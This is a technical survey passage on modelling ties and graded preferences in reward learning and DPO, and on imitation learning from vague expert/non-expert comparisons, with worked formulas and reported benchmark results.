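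$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i+\kappa w_j}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\kappa^2-1)\,w_iw_j}{(w_i+\kappa w_j)(w_j+\kappa w_i)},$$

and the Davidson model of 1970 is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j+2\nu\sqrt{w_iw_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{w_iw_j}}{w_i+w_j+2\nu\sqrt{w_iw_j}}.$$

With $\kappa = 1$ or $\nu = 0$ there are no ties, and both reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, trace the formulas to different ideas about the evaluator. Rao and Kupper assumed that the evaluator perceives the reward gap plus random noise and declares a tie if the result falls within a threshold of perception, between $-\log\kappa$ and $\log\kappa$. Davidson wanted the odds of a win against a loss to stay at $w_i/w_j$ whether or not ties are possible, and made the probability of a tie proportional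 to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

Both parameters are easiest to read from equal options. These tie with probability $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ under Rao–Kupper and $\nu/(1+\nu)$ under Davidson, so $\kappa = 3$ and $\nu = 1$ each mean that equal options tie half the time. (Some papers, such as *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), write $\nu$ for what is $2\nu$ here, so a value copied from one paper to another may be off by a factor of two.)

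The Davidson and Rao–Kupper models differ in how ties affect the decisive answers. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's as a *gated* model, in which one step determines whether the evaluator gives a decisive answer and another picks the side with ordinary Bradley–Terry odds. Rao–Kupper doesn't separate these steps, because the same threshold controls both how often people decide and how often they are right when they do.

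### What dropping ties does to the reward

In a Rao–Kupper model with $\kappa = 3$ and a true reward gap of 2, $w_i/w_j = e^2 \approx 7.39$. The better option wins with probability $7.39/10.39 \approx 71\%$, loses with probability $1/23.2 \approx 4\%$, and ties with probability 25%. If the learner discards the ties, the odds among the remaining answers are about 16.5 to 1, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of $\log 16.5 \approx 2.8$ rather than 2.

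The gap grows because the threshold turns almost two thirds of the mistakes into ties, but only about a fifth of the correct answers. Without the threshold, the same evaluator would pick the better option 88% of the time and the worse one 12% of the time.

Another common approach records a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) considers this heuristic less natural than modelling ties. In the example, the better option's average score becomes $0.71 + 0.12 = 0.83$, and the fitted gap shrinks to 1.6. The table gives both errors for other gaps.

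| True gap | Wins | Ties | Losses | Fitted gap, ties dropped | Fitted gap, ties as one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 48% | 17% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 11% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 4% | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 1% | 5.05 | 3.51 |

Dropping ties mostly stretches the reward scale and coding them as one half mostly compresses it, but neither changes which option is better. In policy training, stretching every reward gap by a factor of 1.4 has the same effect as lowering the KL penalty $\beta$ from 0.1 to about 0.07, so tuning $\beta$ can undo most of the stretching. The distortion does more damage when it varies across the data.

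Under Davidson's model, dropping ties leaves the fitted gap $\log(w_i/w_j)$ correct, because the odds among decisive answers are still $w_i/w_j$. Counting a tie as half a win for each option shrinks the gap, and when $\nu = 2$ it cuts every gap exactly in half.

### Is a forced choice a coin flip?

Many forms don't offer a tie at all. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, analysed this case by assuming that the evaluator follows Rao–Kupper and settles each tie by a coin flip. On average a coin flip has the same effect as coding the tie as one half, so the fitted gap $\hat\Delta$ is again too small. For a true gap $\Delta$,

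$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\kappa + (1+\kappa^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\kappa^2+2\kappa e^{-\Delta}},$$

and the error never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\kappa^2}{2\kappa}$, which is 0.51 for $\kappa = 3$. Coin flips are noisier than halves, however. When the options are equal and tie half the time, a coin flip doubles the variance of each answer, so a form without a tie button needs about twice as many answers for the same precision.

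The bias depends on the coin-flip assumption. An evaluator who perceives a difference too small to report as a preference may still pick the better option when forced to choose. If evaluators always choose according to the difference they perceive, forced choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly and the bias disappears. In the example with a gap of 2, they would resolve 69% of their ties correctly instead of 50%.

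Liu, Ge and Zhu propose solving the equation for $\Delta$ during training and subtracting the bias. They tried this with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot replies. For a model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on test preferences was 53.3% without the correction, 60.4% with $\kappa = 5$ and 59.6% with $\kappa = 10$. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, Llama3-70b and Qwen2-72b judged replies from the corrected and uncorrected versions. Excluding ties, the corrected version won 55.8% of Llama3-70b's judgements and 53.7% of Qwen2-72b's. These gains are modest, and the right $\kappa$ for HH-RLHF is unknown because its labellers could not record ties.

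### Training a policy on ties

Discarding close pairs is normal practice in DPO. Chen, Yang and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, whose developers kept only pairs in which annotators marked one response as "significantly better" or "better" than the other. To test whether the discarded pairs could be useful, Chen and Yang's team built two versions of DPO, one with the Rao–Kupper formula (DPO-RK) and one with Davidson's (DPO-D). *TODO*, another 2024 method, also trains language models on three-way preferences.

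In both versions, a win pushes the policy's implied reward gap up, and a tie pulls it towards zero. If the implied gap is 2 and the label is a tie, the pull is 0.67 under Rao–Kupper with $\kappa = 3$ and 0.23 under Davidson with $\nu = 1$. Coding the tie as one half in ordinary DPO gives a pull of 0.38.

For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and 800 of each for French to English. For summaries, they used an initial DPO model to choose the pair with the smallest implied reward gap for each prompt, which gave about 14,000 pairs.

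Ordinary DPO did worse when it also trained on tied pairs, treating one side as the winner, than when it trained on clear pairs alone. DPO-RK and DPO-D used the same ties and performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone. The main effect of the ties in these two methods was to keep the policy closer to the reference model.

The models also learned to recognize ties. On 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied translation pairs held out from training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the Rao–Kupper rule gave these accuracies:

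| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

DPO trained only on clear pairs often gave one of two nearly equal translations a preference probability close to 1. Its implied reward gaps on tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for DPO-RK. But no human had labelled any of these pairs a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues knew of no substantial preference dataset with annotated ties, and suggested that annotation forms that don't allow ties may have pushed human answers towards the Bradley–Terry model.

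Liu, Ge and Zhu used language models to label the missing ties. Among more than 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs, Llama3-70b labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2-72b labelled 3,553. They then varied the proportion of ties in the training data. Tie-aware DPO improved relative to ordinary DPO as the share of ties grew, and did best when every training pair was a tie. In that case ordinary DPO learns from preferences that may be arbitrary, so the result is stronger evidence that treating ties as wins is harmful than that adding ties improves a normal dataset.

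### Labels for how much better

Annotators sometimes grade how much better one response is, with answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) turn each grade into a number between 0 and 1 and use it as the target in the Bradley–Terry loss. "Slightly better" might be 0.75, and a tie is 0.5. This is valid if the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response. They therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that response.

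They tested the idea with labels from a large reward model, which they treated as correct. The table shows the accuracy of two smaller reward models on RewardBench, a separate test set.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option accounts for most of the gain, but the simulation favours it. If 80% of people prefer a response, the simulated annotator picks it 60% of the time, declares a tie 40% of the time, and never picks the other response. An annotator with two options picks the other response 20% of the time. The three-level labels are therefore much cleaner than those of a Rao–Kupper evaluator, who still makes mistakes. The benefit was less consistent in a second experiment, which varied the share of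 ties in a dataset of 32,768 examples. With a quarter of the examples tied, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma but stayed at about 77% for Llama. With only ties, both models failed, because a constant reward fits such data perfectly.

Liu, Pan and colleagues also argue against tie models such as Rao–Kupper. A reward model doesn't need to predict ties, they write, and every additional grade would bring another parameter to tune. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, answer the second point by learning the thresholds together with the reward. For grades $k$ in order from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", their model is

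$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - \Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and the $\zeta_k$ are increasing thresholds. With only three grades and thresholds at $\pm\log\kappa$, this is the Rao–Kupper model. A penalty on the size of the thresholds is necessary, because otherwise a model that fits every label could keep lowering its loss by scaling up the rewards and thresholds together.

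They trained on the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, which have human labels on a seven-point scale, and compared the method with hand-set alternatives, including fixed numerical targets like those of Liu, Pan and colleagues. Across two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks, the version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average in seven of twelve cases. On HelpSteer2 with Llama, its RewardBench average was 84.3%, compared with 80.2% for the best hand-set method, but with Zephyr it was 76.8%, compared with 80.7%. The advantage is clearer for predicting the grade itself. On 448 test pairs, the method's prediction was within one grade of the human label 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% for the other reward models with thresholds fitted afterwards.

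### What human ties depend on

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, has since supplied the ties from human evaluators that the 2024 studies lacked. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three collections of its votes, with 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons. Between 30% and 40% were draws. The usual rating systems move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. When Tang, Zhang and colleagues skipped these updates, the ratings predicted later votes, including draws, more accurately. The relative improvement was 3.0% for Elo, the chess rating system, and 0.5% to 1.1% for three others.

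Draws were also only weakly related to how close the two models' ratings were. In a sample of 3,000, they were 37% more likely when GPT-4.1 judged the question very easy and 35% more likely when it judged the question highly objective. Two models of very different strength can both correctly answer an easy factual question, such as what the capital of France is.

This limits what one can infer from a tie, but it doesn't refute the threshold models. An Arena rating describes a language model's average quality over all questions, while a reward model scores individual responses. Two correct answers to an easy question may well deserve equal rewards, even if one language model is much better overall. The result suggests that a tie should affect the rewards of the two responses but not the ranking of the language models that produced them.

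Simulated tie rates are also unreliable estimates of human ones. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a collection of 13,952 comparisons of arguments, people labelled 14% to 18% as ties, depending on the aspect of quality. Mistral-7B, a small language model, labelled up to 92% as ties on the same task.

### Dropping, halving or modelling

The best treatment depends on why people tie and on whether the size of the reward gap matters.

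Dropping ties is reasonable when they reflect the question or the evaluator's mood more than the gap between the responses, as Davidson's gate allows. It also works when the project needs only the order of the responses and has plenty of decisive judgements about each one. It is a poor choice when many responses are close, because it discards most of the data and may leave some responses with no comparisons linking them to the rest.

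Coding ties as one half suits a project that will tune $\beta$ anyway and has no reliable estimate of the threshold. It compresses the reward scale, but it needs no new parameter and keeps the tied pairs, which stop the policy from learning a difference where evaluators saw none.

Modelling ties is worthwhile when the reward's scale matters, as in a pessimistic policy that weighs reward against uncertainty, and when the data contain enough ties to estimate $\kappa$ or $\nu$. Held-out likelihood over all three outcomes can show which formula fits better. A simpler check compares the decisive answers of evaluators who tie often with those of evaluators who tie rarely, on the same pairs. With a reward gap of 1, Rao–Kupper predicts that decisive answers are right 81% of the time for people with $\kappa = 3$ and 73% of the time for people who never tie. Davidson predicts 73% for both groups.

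### "Equal" and "cannot tell" on the form

A person may press a tie button because the replies are equally good, because both are useless, or because the subject is beyond them. Only the first two answers are evidence about the reward gap. HelpSteer's middle grade, as Afsharrad and colleagues describe it, combines "approximately equal" with "unsure", so no later analysis can separate them. A form can do so with distinct buttons:

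| Answer | When to use it | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| A is better, or B is better | The evaluator sees a difference that matters | Records a win |
| Equally good | Both are acceptable and neither is better | Records a tie |
| Equally bad | Neither is acceptable and neither is better | Records a tie and a separate mark for low quality |
| Cannot tell | The evaluator lacks the knowledge or time to judge | Records no preference and sends the pair to someone else |

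Arena votes show why evaluators should be able to mark two answers as equally bad, separately from a tie. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from an average level of 17.1%, while the share of ties didn't change. Individual voters became stricter over time, and newcomers were stricter from their first recorded vote. Yet the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024. People had raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing their view of which answer was better. If the form had only a single tie button, the same change would look as if voters were becoming less able to tell the answers apart.

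A short follow-up can test whether an evaluator says "equal" because they cannot see a difference. The evaluator sees 200 of their own "equal" pairs again and has to choose one option from each. If the choices agree with other people's consensus about half the time, the evaluator probably cannot see the difference. Agreement of 60% would be almost three standard errors above chance, which would suggest that the evaluator sees some difference but is cautious, and that their forced choices carry information.

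### When evaluators have different thresholds

Suppose Ana never calls a tie, so her $\kappa$ is 1, while Ben has $\kappa = 9$ and calls 80% of equal pairs ties. They judge quality identically. If the true reward gap is 1, a fit that drops ties estimates the gap as 1 from Ana's answers and 1.78 from Ben's. A fit that counts each tie as half a win for each option estimates it as 1 and 0.39. If Ana labels the programming questions and Ben labels the medical ones, the reward model will learn that quality matters more in one subject than in the other, even though the difference comes entirely from who labelled each subject.

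Assigning pairs at random removes this link to the subject, but the pooled answers still don't fit one threshold. If the true gap is 2 and Ana and Ben give equal numbers of answers, the pool has 67% wins, 27% ties and 7% losses. The Rao–Kupper model that reproduces these shares has a gap of only 1.66, because Ana gives most of the losses and Ben gives all the ties.

Dropping ties also changes how much each evaluator's preferences count. When options are nearly equal, Ana gives five decisive answers for every one of Ben's. If they disagree about style, the learned reward will favour Ana's preferences, even though nobody decided to give them more weight. Methods that deliberately mix expert and non-expert labels also have to deal with this imbalance.

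The direct remedy is to fit a separate threshold for each evaluator and one shared reward. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for correcting rankings by AI judges, is compared with a Davidson model of this kind. *OSCAR* codes ties as one half and learns a sensitivity for each judge, which multiplies the reward gap. This can also work, because coding ties as one half mostly rescales the gap, and only rescales it when $\nu = 1$ in Davidson's model. Both methods need evaluators to label some of the same pairs, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether Ben ties often because of his threshold or because he received closer pairs.

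## Learning when only large quality differences are labelled

Some evaluators have such a high threshold that they can only tell an expert's work from a non-expert's. In *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train a policy on these evaluators' comparisons by *imitation learning*, in which the learner copies demonstrations of a task instead of maximizing a known reward. They call the problem *vaguely pairwise imitation learning*.

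In one example, crowd workers with little expertise compare routes through a maze. Paths 1 and 2 have the same length, and so do paths 3 and 4, so a worker cannot rank the paths within either pair. The worker can only distinguish an expert's path from a non-expert's.

Large collections of demonstrations often mix skill levels. Standard imitation methods treat every demonstration as an expert's. The paper that introduced *VILD* (2019), a method for demonstrations of mixed quality, suggests that they therefore tend to learn average performance. Removing the worst demonstrations can help a great deal, as it did in a robotics study that *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites, but someone must first identify which ones to remove.

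### Two piles, each still a mixture

Let $\alpha$ be the share of expert trajectories in the pool. The annotator draws two trajectories at random and puts one on a "better" pile and the other on a "worse" pile. If exactly one comes from an expert, it always goes on the better pile. If both or neither do, the annotator assigns them at random. The table shows the three cases for a pool that is 30% expert.

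| Pair | Probability | With $\alpha = 0.3$ | Better pile receives | Worse pile receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | $\alpha^2$ | 9% | Expert | Expert |
| One of each | $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ | 42% | Expert | Non-expert |
| Two non-experts | $(1-\alpha)^2$ | 49% | Non-expert | Non-expert |

The better pile is therefore 9% + 42% = 51% expert, and the worse pile is 9% expert. Write $p_E$ and $p_N$ for the distributions of expert and non-expert behaviour, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ for those of the better and worse piles. Then

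$$p_+ = 0.51\,p_E + 0.49\,p_N, \qquad p_- = 0.09\,p_E + 0.91\,p_N.$$

Multiplying the first equation by 0.91 and the second by 0.49 gives both the same amount of $p_N$, so subtracting one from the other leaves only expert behaviour:

$$p_E = \frac{0.91\,p_+ - 0.49\,p_-}{0.42}.$$

Suppose 80% of expert routes and 20% of non-expert routes cross a bridge. The bridge then appears in 50.6% of the routes in the better pile and 25.4% of those in the worse pile. The formula recovers the expert rate, $(0.91\times 0.506 - 0.49\times 0.254)/0.42 = 0.80$, without requiring anyone to know which individual routes came from experts.

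For any $\alpha$, the better pile is $2\alpha-\alpha^2$ expert and the worse pile is $\alpha^2$ expert. The same subtraction gives

$$p_E = \frac{1+\alpha}{2\alpha}\,p_+ - \frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}\,p_- .$$

This algebra comes from research on classification. Lu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier*, proved that a classifier's error can be estimated without bias from two unlabelled datasets with known, different shares of the positive class, but not from one unlabelled dataset. Feng, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, trained classifiers from pairs in which one item was more likely to be positive than the other. In the maze, the vague comparisons split one pool into two piles with different shares of experts.

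### The cost when experts are rare

Lu and colleagues calculate their correction weights by dividing by the difference between the two shares, which is $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ here. This difference is close to zero when experts are very rare or very common, so the piles are nearly alike in both cases, but the consequences for imitation differ between them. The table assumes 100 compared pairs.

| Experts in pool | Experts in better pile | Experts in worse pile | Weight on better pile | Weight on worse pile | Equivalent number of known expert trajectories | Pairs with one of each |
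|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 2 | 18 |
| 30% | 51% | 9% | 2.17 | −1.17 | 17 | 42 |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 90% | 99% | 81% | 1.06 | −0.06 | 90 | 18 |

The piles' shares of expert routes differ by 18 percentage points whether 10% or 90% of the pool is expert. With 10%, the formula subtracts one large quantity from another of nearly the same size. If chance raises the share of the better pile's routes that use the bridge by 3 points, the estimate for experts rises by 16.5 points. With 90%, the better pile is almost entirely expert and needs hardly any correction. The calculation for non-expert behaviour fails there, with weights of −4.5 and 5.5, but an imitator doesn't need it.

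The equivalent number of expert trajectories is $2\alpha^2/(1+\alpha^2)$ times the number of pairs. This measures the formula's precision when the quantity being averaged has the same mean and variance in both groups. If the groups differ, the estimate is even noisier. When 10% of trajectories are expert, 100 pairs contain about 20 expert trajectories but give an estimate only as precise as one from two trajectories known to be expert.

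A "cannot tell" button would avoid most of this loss. Cai and colleagues point out that discarding the indistinguishable pairs would leave one set of only experts and another of only non-experts, but they kept those pairs to study learning from mixtures. When 10% of the pool is expert and the annotator is accurate, the button would identify 18 expert trajectories, nine times the equivalent number without it. When more than about 57% of the pool is expert, discarding pairs wastes more than the correction does, although a learner could still use the pairs marked "cannot tell". The correction is thus most useful for data from forms that forced annotators to choose.

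### Estimating the share of experts

The formula requires $\alpha$, which is usually unknown. To find it, Cai and colleagues use *mixture proportion estimation*. The task is to estimate $\beta$ in a mixture $U = \beta P + (1-\beta)N$ from samples of $U$ and $P$, without any samples of $N$. The better pile has this form because

$$p_+ = \beta_1 p_- + (1-\beta_1)\,p_E, \qquad \beta_1 = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

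With $\alpha = 0.3$, the better pile is equivalent to a mixture of 54% worse pile and 46% pure expert behaviour. The worse pile's share of this mixture, $\beta_1$, is the largest fraction of the worse pile that can be subtracted from the better pile without making the frequency of any behaviour negative. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives an equivalent rule, due to Blanchard and colleagues, that $\beta_1$ is the smallest ratio of a behaviour's frequency in the better pile to its frequency in the worse pile. For a mistake that only non-experts make, this ratio is $0.49/0.91 = 0.54$. The share of experts is then $\alpha = (1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1) = 0.3$.

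This works only if expert and non-expert behaviour are *mutually irreducible*, which means that neither contains any amount of the other as a component. Roughly, each group must do some things that the other almost never does. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) explains that without such a condition the mixture has several valid solutions, because moving part of $P$ into the unknown $N$ can give the same $U$.

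Suppose experts do everything that non-experts do, at least a tenth as often. The smallest ratio is then 0.59 instead of 0.54, and the estimated share of experts falls from 30% to 26%. The recovered distribution also leaves out the part of expert behaviour that resembles non-expert behaviour. This may be an improvement if that part consists of mistakes, but not if it includes the ordinary moves that connect one good decision to the next. The problem can't be detected from the two piles alone. *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) notes that irreducibility is an assumption about hidden components, so observed mixtures don't test it directly.

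With limited data, the available estimators tend to overestimate $\beta$. Overestimating $\beta_1$ makes $\alpha$ too low. One can also write the worse pile as a mixture that contains the better pile, with proportion $\beta_2 = \alpha/(2-\alpha)$, but overestimating $\beta_2$ makes $\alpha$ too high. When the true $\alpha$ is 10%, overestimating by 0.05 gives 7% from $\beta_1$ and 19% from $\beta_2$. Using 19% in the recovery formula would leave a target that is 42% non-expert. In tests on four simulated robots, the estimates from $\beta_2$ were far too high when experts were rare, while those from $\beta_1$ were only slightly too low. Cai and colleagues therefore use $\beta_1$.

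Robot states have too many dimensions for a direct comparison of frequencies, so the method first compresses them into a single score:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish state–action pairs in the better pile from those in the worse pile.
2. Estimate $\beta_1$ from the classifier's scores, and calculate $\hat\alpha$.
3. Keep the highest-scoring share $2\hat\alpha-\hat\alpha^2$ of the better pile and the lowest-scoring share $1-\hat\alpha^2$ of the worse pile.
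4. Retrain the classifier on the selected data and repeat.

At $\hat\alpha = 0.3$, the third step keeps 51% of the better pile and 91% of the worse pile. This removes probable non-experts from the better pile and probable experts from the worse pile, so the next classifier has cleaner examples. The loop can also amplify an error in $\hat\alpha$. If the estimate is too high, the third step discards too much of the worse pile, including the few expert trajectories there. The second route depends on those trajectories, so its next estimate is even higher.

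### From the two piles to a policy

The last step is to train a policy whose behaviour matches the recovered expert distribution. Cai and colleagues use *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). A discriminator network is trained to distinguish the learner's state–action pairs from the expert's. The policy earns a reward for pairs that the discriminator wrongly classifies as the expert's, and both networks keep training. This training aims to match the expert's *occupancy measure*, which describes how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting less. Only one policy has a given occupancy measure, so an exact match would reproduce the expert's policy.

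Ordinary GAIL needs expert samples. The formula supplies a substitute, which is $2.17\,p_+ - 1.17\,p_-$ when $\alpha = 0.3$. However, the negative term causes overfitting, because the discriminator can increase its objective without limit by giving extreme outputs on individual samples from the worse pile.

COMPILER, the algorithm of Cai and colleagues, avoids subtraction by adding the worse pile to the learner's side. It trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ so that

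$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,p_{\pi_\theta} + \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,p_- \;\approx\; p_+ .$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the discriminator compares the better pile with a blend of 46% learner behaviour and 54% worse pile. If the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the blend is $0.46 + 0.54\times 0.09 = 51\%$ expert, the same as the better pile. The full objective, for a discriminator $D$, is

$$\min_\theta\max_D\; 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\pi_\theta}}\log D + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_-}\log D + (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_+}\log(1-D).$$

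All the weights are positive, but learning is still harder when experts are rare. With $\alpha = 0.1$, only 18% of the blend comes from the learner, so even a large change in its behaviour has little effect on the discriminator's input. The COMPILER-E version starts by estimating $\alpha$. Cai and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed policy, the discriminator's objective approaches its best possible value as the number of trajectories grows, but this does not guarantee that the policy converges to the expert's.

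### Results on four simulated robots

Cai and colleagues tested the algorithms on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d, four standard tasks in which a simulated robot learns to move. Each pool held 100 trajectories. Between 10% and 50% of them, depending on the pool, came from one expert and the rest from two weaker agents, all trained by reinforcement learning. On Hopper, for example, the expert's average return (total reward in an episode) was 3,606, and the weaker agents' were 1,142 and 1,818.

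The table shows average returns over five runs, first with 10% experts in the pool and then with 50%. T-REX fits a reward function to ranked demonstrations, and here it treated everything in the better pile as preferable to everything in the worse pile. CAIL estimates how much to trust each demonstration and received quality labels for 5% of the trajectories. The COMPILER-E column shows results with Best Bin Estimation, one of two estimators that the researchers tried.

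| Task | GAIL, experts only | GAIL, better pile | T-REX | CAIL | COMPILER | COMPILER-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,195 / 1,179 | 862 / 834 | −308 / −559 | 729 / 1,024 | 923 / 1,176 | 893 / 1,171 |
| Hopper | 3,205 / 3,208 | 2,890 / 3,059 | 2,778 / 2,526 | 1,663 / 3,613 | 2,968 / 3,369 | 3,305 / 3,340 |
| Swimmer | 100 / 99 | 75 / 96 | 7 / 1 | 50 / 102 | 99 / 100 | 90 / 102 |
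| Walker2d | 3,470 / 3,328 | 2,884 / 2,936 | 1,007 / 2,091 | 2,024 / 3,164 | 3,343 / 3,669 | 3,365 / 3,650 |

Excluding GAIL trained only on experts, a version of COMPILER had the highest average in 18 of the 20 combinations of task and expert share. CAIL was first in the other two, both with 50% experts. COMPILER-E, which estimates $\alpha$, did about as well as COMPILER. With the other estimator, Kernel Mean, COMPILER-E did noticeably worse on HalfCheetah, with a return of 827 instead of 1,022 at 20% experts.

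COMPILER's advantage over plain GAIL is less uniform. On Hopper with 10% experts, its lead of 78 points is smaller than the standard deviation of either method. Some of the other baselines were implausibly weak. Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, scored near or below zero on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, even when 75% of its data came from the expert. The non-expert demonstrators scored much higher than that.

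The poor T-REX results do not establish Cai and colleagues' conclusion that preference-based methods cannot solve this problem without explicit preference information. If we draw one trajectory from each pile at $\alpha = 0.3$, the better pile gives an expert's trajectory and the other pile a non-expert's 46% of the time, while the reverse happens only 4% of the time. In the remaining draws, both trajectories come from experts or both from non-experts, so these pairs favour neither group. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to such pairs should therefore still rank experts above non-experts. T-REX ran with its default settings, so a lack of tuning may explain part of its failure.

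### How much a wrong share or a careless annotator matters

Cai and colleagues also tested COMPILER with errors of up to 5% in $\alpha$. It kept at least 96% of its usual return on all four tasks. But they ran this test only with 50% experts, and of the shares they used, this is the one where the method is least sensitive to such errors. Entering 0.55 when the true share is 0.50 leaves a target distribution that is 4.5% non-expert, while entering 0.15 when the true share is 0.10 leaves one that is 30% non-expert.

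Annotator mistakes are also a separate source of error from a wrong $\alpha$. If the annotator reverses a fraction $e$ of the pairs that contain one expert and one non-expert, the piles become more alike, and the formula gives a target with a non-expert share of $2(1-\alpha)e$. With 30% experts and one reversal in ten, that share is 14%. The experiments included neither an annotator nor such mistakes. The researchers filled the piles from the known sources in exactly the proportions that the formula predicts.

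### When there are more than two levels of quality

The derivation assumes that the non-expert part of both piles has the same distribution. This holds when the annotator cannot distinguish one non-expert from another, but it fails when the annotator sees more than the model allows. Suppose a pool is 30% expert, 35% mediocre and 35% poor, and the annotator can order all three correctly. The piles then contain:

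| Behaviour | Better pile | Worse pile | Recovered "expert" distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 51% | 9% | 100% |
| Mediocre | 37% | 33% | 41% |
| Poor | 12% | 58% | −41% |

The expert shares are the same as before, but mediocre trajectories now appear in the better pile more often than poor ones do. The formula therefore adds mediocre behaviour to the target and subtracts poor behaviour to balance it, and the result gets worse as the annotator gets better at telling the two apart. The experiments avoided this by drawing both weaker agents' trajectories without regard to which agent was better. A ranking or threshold model is probably a better description of human demonstrators, whose skill varies continuously.

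COMPILER also aims only to match the expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which builds on GAIL, warns that the rewards GAIL learns may not correspond to a true reward, so they cannot be relied on to train a policy that beats the demonstrations. A reward fitted to rankings can sometimes train such a policy. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), T-REX continued to outperform the best demonstrations on a simple pole-balancing task even as the researchers restricted training to worse ones. Results on harder tasks varied more by task and method.

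### Using demonstrators' identities instead of comparisons

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recovers expert behaviour without comparison labels. Its method, LEOS-IL, instead uses a record of who gave each demonstration. If Ana acts optimally 90% of the time and Ben 10% of the time, their demonstrations form two mixtures with different shares of optimal behaviour, like the better and worse piles.

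The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state–action pair. A pair that is much more likely to have come from Ana than from Ben is probably optimal. When the expertise levels are known, a formula converts the classifier's predictions into the probability that a pair is optimal. Pan and colleagues adapted this formula from *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021), which assumes the levels are given. LEOS-IL instead starts from random levels, then alternates between updating the classifier and re-estimating the levels by counting how much of each person's data the classifier labels optimal. It restarts if the estimated levels are nearly equal.

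Without comparisons, the data don't determine which of the two kinds of behaviour is good. Swapping the labels would make Ana the 10% demonstrator and Ben the 90% one, and the model would fit equally well. Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five predictions, though one check worked about as well. The method also needs some behaviours that are certainly optimal and others that are certainly not, an assumption similar to mutual irreducibility.

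The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train a policy with the optimality score as its reward, while the scoring model continues to learn from the policy's behaviour. The experiments used six simulated demonstrators with 5,000 state–action pairs each. Their expertise ranged from 10% to 90% in one test and from 5% to 15% in the other. The table gives average returns, with the wide range first.

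| Task | GAIL, optimal data only | GAIL, all data | LEOS-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,660 / 5,542 | 1,387 / 1,440 | 6,085 / 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,278 / 9,194 | 3,036 / 3,163 | 8,751 / 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 294 / 244 | 77 / 37 | 305 / 195 |
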